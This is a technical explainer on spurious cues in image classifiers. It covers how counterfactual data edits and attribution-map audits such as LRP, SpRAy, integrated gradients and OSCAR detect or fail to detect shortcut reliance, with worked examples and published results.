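Training on word replacements or insertions helped with the same type of edit but hurt with every other type shown. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, did less harm. Accuracy on a different collection of texts rose when the researchers mixed more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

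Simply collecting more edits did not have this effect. Beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better accuracy on the other collection than edited data. Edits also helped less with a better model. BERT's accuracy was 59.7% with unedited data and 60.2% with edits, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, fell from 73.8% with unedited data to 70.0% with edits. A stronger model may already learn from ordinary text what it could learn from a narrow set of edits.

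Cutting out the whole bird largely avoids the problem because it removes all the core features together. If an editor instead turned gulls into crows by repainting only the plumage, training on the edited images would teach the model to ignore the bill and the feet.

### When edits cover only some of the cues

A cue is *covered* if the edits randomise it. Alavi works out what happens when some cues are covered and others are not, for a linear classifier with unlimited training data, every input edited, balanced classes, and features that are independent of one another given the label. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has strength log(p / (1 − p)), so a 95% cue has strength 2.94 and a 50% cue has none. The margin in each group is

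core strength + uncovered cues that suggest the right label − uncovered cues that suggest the wrong one.

The classifier is right if the margin is positive. Covered cues do not affect it. Suppose the core has strength 2, cue A has strength 2 and cue B has strength 3:

| Misleading cues | Nothing covered | A covered | B covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Only A | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
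| Only B | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| A and B | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Covering A raises the worst margin from −3 to −1, but the model now misclassifies the group where only B is misleading. It had classified that group correctly because A and the core feature together outweighed B. Worst-group accuracy is zero before and after, so it reflects neither change.

Researchers often describe this as increased reliance on B, although the classifier gives B the same weight as before. Reversing B still moves the score by 6, but it now changes the predicted label of a typical example, whose margin falls from 5 to −1 instead of from 7 to 1. A flip-rate test for B would therefore show an increase, but a score-change test would not.

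In this model, covering another cue never lowers the worst margin. The developer does not have to cover every cue, because all groups are classified correctly once the core is stronger than the uncovered cues combined. Starting with the strongest cue is therefore most efficient. In the example, covering B leaves a tie in two groups, which Alavi counts as an error, but with a slightly stronger core every group would be classified correctly. However, developers may not know which cue is strongest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MiMu* that networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and they warn that removing a cue without knowing its strength may leave a stronger one in place.

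The UrbanCars data set comes from an earlier study of this effect, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022). Its two cues, the background and a nearby object, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently, so neither matches in only 0.25% of the images. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that rare combination, so Li and colleagues also report how far accuracy drops when only the background does not match, when only the object does not, and when neither does. They found that many methods reduce one of these drops but increase another. In Alavi's replication, Just Train Twice reduced the background drop from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the object drop from 10.1 to 16.4, though the last figure varied by almost five points between runs. Just Train Twice reweights examples instead of editing them, so the effect is not limited to edited data.

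The evidence of the effect in ordinary photographs is weaker. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every test image, a standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A network trained on images with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. But ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the 12-point difference amounts to six images, and this network's overall accuracy fell by less than the standard network's.

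Alavi tested the theory more directly with bird photographs that contained two cues, a background that matched the label 95% of the time and a faint watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Covering only the background raised it to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on photographs where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Covering both gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%.

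The losses were much larger in the small pictures of cats and dogs with artificial cues. When Alavi randomised four of the eight cues, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only the other cues were misleading. Randomising some cues had not made the network less reliant on cues in general. Developers who report results only for the randomised cues will miss this loss, so the report needs to include the accuracy of every group, including those where a cue that was not randomised is misleading.

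### How many wrong labels the training can tolerate

A false accept does more damage in training than in testing. If an edit turns a gull into a crow and the image keeps the label "waterbird", the model learns that the bird is an unreliable guide. Suppose the core agrees with the label with probability p, and a share δ of the training images are false accepts. The core then agrees with the label with probability

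p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ.

The model is right in every group as long as the core remains stronger than the uncovered cues, whose strengths add up to R. Alavi shows that this holds when δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

For a 98% core and one uncovered 90% cue, σ(R) is 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.08/0.96, or 8.3%. At that rate the core agrees with the label in 90% of the training images, the same as the cue. With full coverage, R is 0, σ(R) is 0.5 and the tolerance is 50%, because no uncovered cue remains and the core only has to predict the label better than chance.

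These figures assume that the classes are equally common. If they aren't, the model is biased towards the common class, and the core must outweigh that bias too. If the rare class makes up a share π of the examples, the correction adds log((1 − π)/π) to R. When 21% of the examples are waterbirds, one tolerance falls from 8.3% to 0.9% and the other from 50% to about 20%.

In the two-cue bird experiment, Alavi covered the background, left the watermark uncovered and replaced the bird in 5% of the training images with a bird of the other class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The original formula, with a perfectly reliable core, had allowed 10% false accepts, and the corrected one allows 3%. Alavi derived the correction after seeing this failure, so its agreement with the result does not independently confirm it. With the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, with no threshold.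 The formula is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for setting an acceptable error rate.

Even one false accept can make a model fail on the worst group if an uncovered cue matches the label in every training image. Suppose a crow labeled "waterbird" carries the watermark typical of waterbirds. If the model doesn't use the background, it can't distinguish this image from a real crow with a misleading watermark, so fitting the false accept means getting the real crow wrong. In a simulation with a linear model, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model fitted it. A penalty on large weights prevented this.

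Some training methods also make false accepts more harmful. Alavi's usual method penalises the model for giving different outputs to an image and its edited version. This makes sense when only the background has changed, but when the bird has changed too, the penalty trains the model to give similar outputs for a gull and a crow. With both cues covered and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this penalty and 96.9% without it.

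### Exact and generated edits

The best results above come from data sets that researchers built by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could change the background without altering any pixel of the bird. Most developers would have to use an image generator to edit their images. Alavi compared the two methods, using an automatic search to choose what to edit in both cases. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

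| Data set | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with two cues | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Spawrious (dogs in different places) | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |

Generated edits helped on four of the five data sets but left a wide gap on the three where exact edits were available. False accepts cannot explain much of this gap, because the generator altered the object in less than 0.3% of the edited training images on those three. The main cause seems to be edits that failed to change the cue, as in the tests of the previous section. On CelebA, the validator rejected most attempts to change a person's gender, and Alavi retrained only the last layer.

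A failed edit leaves the original correlation in the training data. If a 95% cue is randomised in only half of the images, it still agrees with the label in 72.5% of them. Its strength in log-odds falls from 2.94 to 0.97, a third of the original value. The same happens when a developer deliberately mixes edited and original images in equal parts, which is common practice. The training record should therefore give the measured agreement between cue and label in the final training set, not only the number of edits.

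### Cues that the editing adds

Edits can also create new cues. Chang and colleagues removed objects from the nine-class images with a rectangular cut, because an object-shaped hole would have revealed what the object was. In Joshi and He's data, editors often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". Sentences with a negation were already more likely to be contradictions, and the edits strengthened that link. On sentence pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% with edited data.

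A subtler bias arises when editors consider only the most likely origin of an example. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) describe a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful, where the spurious cue is whether the reviewer likes the product. Most reviewers are straightforward, so an editor who sees a positive review assumes the writer liked the product and writes a negative version. But the writer may have disliked the product and been sarcastic, and in this example sarcastic reviewers who like a product write in a neutral tone. The editor never writes that neutral version, so the model can still treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that this kind of editing generally gives a weaker invariance than intended, and they recommend that editors work from all the likely origins of an example.

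For images, the simplest precaution is to put all classes through the same editing steps. If a developer generates images only for the missing group, such as waterbirds on land, the model can learn to predict that group's label from traces the generator leaves in the images.

### The cost in accuracy

Removing a cue usually lowers accuracy on data like the training set. In the example with strengths 2, 2 and 3, the core agrees with the label 88.1% of the time. A model that uses all three features is right 97.6% of the time on such data, so covering both cues lowers accuracy by 9.5 points. If the developer covers only A, the model always follows B, which is stronger than the core, and is right 95.3% of the time. This model would look better on average accuracy than the one that uses only the core.

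In practice, how much accuracy a model loses depends on how well it can learn the core feature. When exact edits covered both cues, accuracy on data like the training set fell from 98.9% to 98.5% for Alavi's birds and from 98.5% to 97.3% for UrbanCars. For the cats and dogs, accuracy was 99.2% before the edits, but the core feature alone supports only about 73%. That network learned from 8,000 small images with no pretraining, and it had relied almost entirely on the cues.

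A small drop in average accuracy therefore doesn't justify rejecting an edited training set, and an edit can fail even when average accuracy doesn't drop. When Chang and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise, accuracy on the usual backgrounds stayed at 98.4%, but the network still misclassified almost a fifth of the birds on unusual backgrounds.

### What a training record proves without a test

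Suppose a developer documents that every training image received a random background, that independent checks confirmed the swaps, and that an audit found no label errors. These records show that the background did not predict the label in that training run. They are good evidence that the model did not learn to use the background during that run, but they do not show that the finished model ignores it.

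A model trained on altered data may still have learned the cue from other data. Most image classifiers start from a network already trained on other, unedited photographs. Li and colleagues tested models that had learned to match images with text from hundreds of millions of web images or more, with no further training on ImageNet. Adding the watermark still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Later training on unedited data can also bring a cue back. The model may also have learned to ignore only the kinds of background it saw in training.

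The record is even weaker evidence about other cues, because altering the data to address one cue can make errors from another more common. It also does not show that the model learned the core feature well. Chang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds ranged from seven points below ordinary training to more than 13 above it, and a reader could not have predicted a loss or a gain from a short description of the method.

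However, a record can be enough to reject the developer's argument. If it shows that the developer only rotated and cropped the images, or edited only half of them, the cue still predicted the label and training still encouraged the model to use it. A sound record also makes a good test result more convincing, because it gives a reason to expect the model to do well in groups that nobody tested. The test should use real photographs with unusual backgrounds, or at least images edited with a different tool from the one used in training, since a model that has learned to ignore pasted backgrounds may still rely on real ones.

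## Carrying out an attribution check

A tester can compute an attribution map from the trained model and the original input, without editing any images. To use maps as evidence about whether the model relies on a cue, the tester has to choose an attribution method, turn the maps into a number and decide which values count as a pass.

### How attribution methods work

The 3-to-1 model from earlier can illustrate most of the common methods. Let its output be the probability of "waterbird", σ(3b + w), where b is the core feature and w the background, each +1 or −1. For a waterbird on water, the probability is 0.98.

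*Plain gradients* measure how fast the output changes when each input value changes slightly. Here they are 0.053 for the bird and 0.018 for the background. Both are small because the probability is already close to 1, even though replacing the bird with a landbird would lower it to 0.12.

*Integrated gradients* reduce this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for an uninformative input, to the actual input x:

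attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With b = w = 0 as the baseline, the score at a fraction α of the way along the path is 4α, and the average slope of σ along the path is (σ(4) − σ(0))/4 = 0.1205. The bird's attribution is 3 × 0.1205, or 0.36, and the background's is 0.12. They sum to 0.48, the difference between the probability for the input (0.98) and for the baseline (0.50).

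*Grad-CAM* uses the feature maps of a convolutional network, usually those of its last convolutional layer. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a ResNet-50 with 224-pixel images, the last convolutional layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so even a tiny token appears as a region at least 32 pixels wide.

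*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

In the method's basic form, the relevances in each layer add up to the output score. For a waterbird on water, the raw score of 4 splits into 3 for the bird and 1 for the background. For a waterbird on land, the score of 2 splits into 3 for the bird and −1 for the background.

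*Shapley values* average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. Adding the water first raises the probability from the same baseline of 0.50 to 0.73, and adding it after the bird raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.98. The average effect of the background is 0.13, which leaves 0.35 of the total increase of 0.48 for the bird. An exact calculation for n features needs 2ⁿ evaluations of the model, so programs group an image's pixels into regions or sample some of the combinations.

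### The audit procedure

A tester who suspects a particular cue can proceed as follows:

1. Choose images that contain the cue and that the developer did not use for training. Mark the cue's region in each one.
2. Train positive controls, which use the cue, and comparison models on data in which the cue does not predict the label.
3. For each of these models, compute maps for the class that the cue favours.
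4. Measure the share of attribution inside the cue's region, Σ |Rₚ| over the region divided by Σ |Rₚ| over the whole image, and compare it with the region's share of the area.
5. Set the pass mark from these results.
6. Only then compute the same share for the model under audit.
7. If the model fails, change the cue to confirm that the output depends on it.

The class in step 3 matters because a cue can lower the score of the class that the model predicts. For a waterbird on land, the land lowers the "waterbird" score. A method that drops negative values, such as Grad-CAM, would then show nothing on the land in a map for "waterbird" but would highlight the land in a map for "landbird". In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a bold watermark that usually accompanied smiling faces had negative relevance for "not smiling".

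Comparing a cue's share of the attribution with its share of the image area is informative for small cues. If the attribution were spread evenly, a token covering 1% of an X-ray would have 1% of it, so a share of 10% would stand out. The comparison is much less useful for a background that covers 70% of a photograph, since a model could rely heavily on the background and still have less than 70% of its attribution there.

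Controls work for cues of any size. In an invented example, the token's share is between 0.8% and 1.9% in five comparison models and between 14% and 31% in five positive controls. The tester sets the pass mark at 3%, so a model with a share of 6% fails. If the two ranges overlapped, the check could not distinguish models that use the token from models that don't, and a pass would not be evidence that a model doesn't use it. Training some controls with a weaker correlation also helps, because a check that detects heavy reliance may miss moderate reliance.

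The tester has to verify that the positive controls use the cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind for text, in which the tester inserts a giveaway word into the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top.

### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

The best-known discovery made with attribution maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. LRP maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and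 rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence of reliance than the maps, but nobody had thought of making them until the maps highlighted the corner.

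A tester who looks at only a few maps could easily have missed the tag. With the tag in a fifth of the horse photographs, ten chosen at random would include no tagged photograph about 11% of the time. If a cue were in only 1% of the images, ten random images would not include it 90% of the time.

### Sorting the maps into clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search whole data sets for such patterns:

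1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are, and build a graph that links each map to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar maps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the maps are connected. A graph with k completely separate clusters has k eigenvalues equal to zero, so a large jump after the first few eigenvalues suggests how many clusters there are.
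5. Group the maps using the corresponding eigenvectors.
6. Look at examples from each cluster and judge whether the highlighted feature is a legitimate one.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps for horses into four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also showed that the deep network, which had looked sound on horses, identified some aeroplanes using the padding added at the edges to make the photographs square. Manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had missed this. Changing the kind of padding strongly changed the network's output.

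The *Reproducibility study* tested SpRAy under much harder conditions. It trained nine networks, eight of them on training and validation data in which the rarest groups had only ten images each, and tried to recover the cue labels from the maps. The table compares each network's worst-group accuracy with the quality of the recovered labels. The last column covers the group where SpRAy did worst and gives the share of images placed in that group that had the right cue label.

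| Data and cue | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (both classes skewed) | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Squares, background brightness (one class skewed) | 12.0% | 98.4% |
| Smiling faces, watermark opacity (both) | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| Smiling faces, watermark opacity (one) | 1.0% | Not usable |
| Blond hair, gender (both) | 38.2% | Not usable |
| Blond hair, gender (one) | 40.6% | Not usable |
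| Tissue slides, colour cast (both) | 9.2% | Not usable |
| Tissue slides, colour cast (one) | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 48.1% | 63.4% |

SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine networks, and the failures included two that misclassified more than 90% of their worst group. Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. On the hair data, the maps often clustered by background colour, which may have been another spurious feature, instead of by gender.

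Even the successes took a lot of human effort. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat their results. Clear-looking maps did not guarantee good clusters, and on the squares, maps that looked poor often separated the groups well.

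### COVID-19 X-rays: maps combined with external data

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined attribution maps with tests on data from other hospitals. They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came mostly from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any visible difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

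The researchers first tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and predictive performance fell by half. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the difference in labelling did not explain it.

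The external test showed that there was a problem, and the maps suggested what it was. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. As a second way to find differences, the researchers trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs, but often also changed the markers and image borders.

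Finally, the researchers tested these suspicions by editing the images. Swapping the side markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks also used the patient's position.

An external test can't replace the other checks, because the same shortcut can work in both collections. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both, so a network that used it could do well on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, since half the performance disappeared on external data and shortcuts probably account for some of the rest, but the researchers did not measure how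 much.

Some spurious cues are not confined to one region of an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A network that used sharpness could still produce an attribution map centred on the lungs, and would then pass a check for attribution outside them.

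### Comparing maps over whole data sets

SpRAy groups maps mainly by where the attribution is, which is why the copyright tag appeared in two clusters. Hinns and Martens (2025) avoid this in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* by grouping attribution according to the part of the image it falls on. A segmentation model finds named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and a program averages the attribution per pixel within each part. The tester can then compare the averages over hundreds of images, even if a part's position varies between them.

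Hinns and Martens tested the method on images of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the zebra training images had one. Accuracy on test images with and without watermarks stayed fairly stable until that share exceeded 25%. Attribution revealed the cue at a lower share than accuracy did. Score changes might have revealed it at an equally low share, but Hinns and Martens did not measure them. The method found the watermark only because "watermark" was on the list of parts.

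They also warn that an average attribution means little by itself, because its scale depends on the method, the data and the model. It has to be compared with the average for another part of the image or for another model.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that makes the second kind of comparison. It uses three models: the audited model, a balanced model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a cue model trained to predict the cue itself. For each model, OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by attribution in each image, and takes each region's median rank across the images. It then removes from the audited model's and cue model's rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that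 the audited model gives more weight than the balanced model to the regions that reveal the cue.

This correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 on CelebA when only 0.5% of the training images broke the link between hair colour and gender. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. On chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue, it fell from about 0.9 towards zero. This method can therefore help with cues that people cannot see or outline.

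This method is hard to apply because it requires labels for the cue, images that line up with one another, and enough balanced data to train a second model. The correlation also does not prove reliance, because two models can use the same region for different reasons. The significance test treats the regions as interchangeable, although neighbouring regions tend to have similar attributions. Some runs used 256 regions, while the Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 have only 49 independent positions, so the p-values are probably too small.

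Achara and colleagues suggest retraining a model until its correlation falls below a threshold chosen in advance. If a developer retrains many times, a model may pass by luck, so the final audit should use new images.

### Choices that change the result

The *baseline* can change the result completely. The table shows the results of applying integrated gradients to the same waterbird on water and the same 3-to-1 model with four baselines.

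| Baseline | Bird | Background | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, w = 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Landbird on land | 0.72 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 0.86 | 0 | 0% |

The third baseline measures the effect of swapping the background, as a test for reliance should, but it requires an edited image. The fourth gives the background no attribution because the baseline already contains water. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to a black bar across an image, even if the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead of a black one. But a blurred photograph of a lake is still mostly blue, so a blurred baseline can hide a model's reliance on the colour of the water.

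The result also depends on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Some also depend too little on the model. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients, gives similar maps whether the network's weights are trained or random. The tester should choose the method before seeing any results, since trying several and reporting the most favourable would make a pass much easier.

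Shapley values depend on how the check handles a missing feature. It can either replace the feature with values drawn independently of the others or average the model's output over inputs that share the known features. Suppose a model uses only the bird, the two classes are equally common, and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. With the second method, learning that the background is water raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.95, because the bird is then probably a waterbird. For a waterbird on water, the background's Shapley value is 0.225 and the bird's is 0.275, although the model ignores the background. The first method correctly gives the background zero, so it is the better choice for testing reliance.

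The *layer* affects both Grad-CAM and SpRAy. In the *Reproducibility study*, it affected SpRAy's labels more than any other setting did. A middle layer worked best for the brightness of the squares, while one of the last layers usually worked best for the more complicated images.

Finally, the tester has to choose which class to explain, and whether to explain its raw score or its probability. The raw score is usually safer, because a probability close to 1 hardly responds to small changes in the input.

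### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. It covers most of the choices above, though it is not an agreed standard. The second column shows, with invented results, how a tester might fill it in for an integrated-gradients check on the metal token in the X-rays.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Pneumonia network, with version and training data; raw score for "pneumonia" |
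| Features and display | Single pixels; absolute values, no smoothing or clipping |
| Baseline | Average training X-ray, repeated with a blurred copy |
| Meaning of absence | The pixel takes its baseline value |
| Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Guaranteed properties | Attributions add up to the difference in score from the baseline |
| Approximation and randomness | Sum within 1% of that difference; five random seeds for each control |
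| Dependence on the model | Maps change when the weights are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | Removing high-attribution pixels lowers the score more than removing random ones; slight noise barely changes the maps |
| Known weaknesses | The hospital can be identified from other parts of the image |

If the audit is of a particular cue, the report should also state how the tester chose the images and marked the cue, what share of the area the cue covers, how each control scored, and how the tester confirmed that the positive controls use the cue. It should give the pass mark and the date the tester set it, along with the spread of results across images, because an average can hide a cue that the model uses in only a few of them.

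## How often attribution checks miss reliance or report it falsely

An attribution check can miss a cue that the model uses, or highlight one that the model ignores. To measure how often each happens, researchers need models whose reliance on a cue is already known, such as those that Adebayo and colleagues trained in 2022 to use a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

### Models with known faults

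They chose three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task they trained positive controls, which used one of these cues, and normal models, which used none.

They then compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They report three main measures:

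- The *known-cue measure* compares a positive control's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the map finds the cue.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the maps of a positive control and a normal model on images without the cue. It represents a reviewer who doesn't know about the cue and has no images that contain it. A high value means that the faulty model's maps look normal.
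- The *false-alarm measure* compares the maps of the two kinds of model on images with the cue. A high value means that the normal model would look suspicious too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

The table gives the results for the tag. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Task and method | Known cue | Normal model against ideal map | False alarm | Cause for concern |
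|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knees, plain gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knees, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knees, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
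| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The known-cue column shows that the maps of models that used the tag highlighted it, but the next column shows that the maps of models that ignored the tag highlighted it almost as much. Averaged over the four methods, the difference between the two columns is 0.16 for hands, 0.07 for knees and 0.02 for dogs. With plain gradients on the dogs, the maps of models that ignored the tag resembled it more closely than the maps of models that used it. A reviewer who saw one map with a bright tag could not have told whether the model used the tag.

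The cause-for-concern values are low for three of the four methods, so the two kinds of model did produce different maps for images without the tag. This difference would rarely help a reviewer, because the image has no tag to highlight and the reviewer usually has no normal model to compare with. Maps from two normal models would also differ to some extent.

Results for the stripes resembled those for the tag, but the methods missed the blur even when the researchers knew what to look for. The known-cue measure for blur ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands, so the size of this failure is uncertain. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues that also found attribution methods ineffective for artefacts people can't readily see. Even if a map correctly highlighted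 the whole background, a reviewer could not tell from it that the problem was the background's sharpness.

The study also tested two alternatives to maps, one of which scores *concepts*. The tester collects images that show a concept, such as a tag or the wrist bones, finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them from other images, and measures how a class score changes along that direction. Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes and did not wrongly indicate reliance in the normal models, but they too missed the blur. They also require the tester to think of the cue. When only clinical concepts were tested, the scores of faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. Dividing images into segments automatically and testing each segment as a concept did not solve this, because the segmentation program isolated the tag in only a quarter of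 the images.

The other alternative ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given test image. For a tagged test image, the positive controls' rankings contained more tagged training images, which is a useful clue if the tester thinks to try a tagged image. However, a common quality score, the share of top-ranked images with the same label as the test image, was better for these faulty models, presumably because every tagged training image belonged to one class.

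### What reviewers did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

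| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who did not know about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations had some effect, as the median was 3 with any of them and 4 without. But training images did not improve participants' judgement, because they made participants just as wary of the normal model. Among participants who knew about the cues, only those who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, while those who saw attribution maps did not.

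These results are from 2022 and concern convolutional networks and older, gradient-based maps. The participants had no pass mark and no control models for comparison, so the study measures unaided inspection, not the audit procedure described in the previous section. Later research has tested other methods and networks, and has concentrated on why maps highlight cues that a model ignores.

### Maps that follow the image instead of the model

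Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already provided part of the explanation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

The *parameter randomisation test* replaces the trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down, and recomputes the map at each stage. The *label randomisation test* shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If a method produces much the same maps for this network as for one trained on the original labels, its maps cannot be showing what the network trained on the original labels learned about them.

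Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps of a bird hardly changed in either case as the researchers randomized the network's weights layer by layer. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar images.

With integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were random, provided the researchers kept the signs of the attributions. When they took absolute values, the correlation stayed high and the outline of the bird remained visible. This happens because integrated gradients scale with each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, bright pixels get large attributions almost regardless of the gradients. The share of attribution inside the cue's region, recommended earlier for audits, also uses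 absolute values, so a tester should apply the randomisation tests to that share as well as to the maps.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement. Plain gradients passed it in 2018 but still gave false alarms on the tagged dogs in 2022. This can happen because a method's output can depend on the model without showing whether the model uses a tag.

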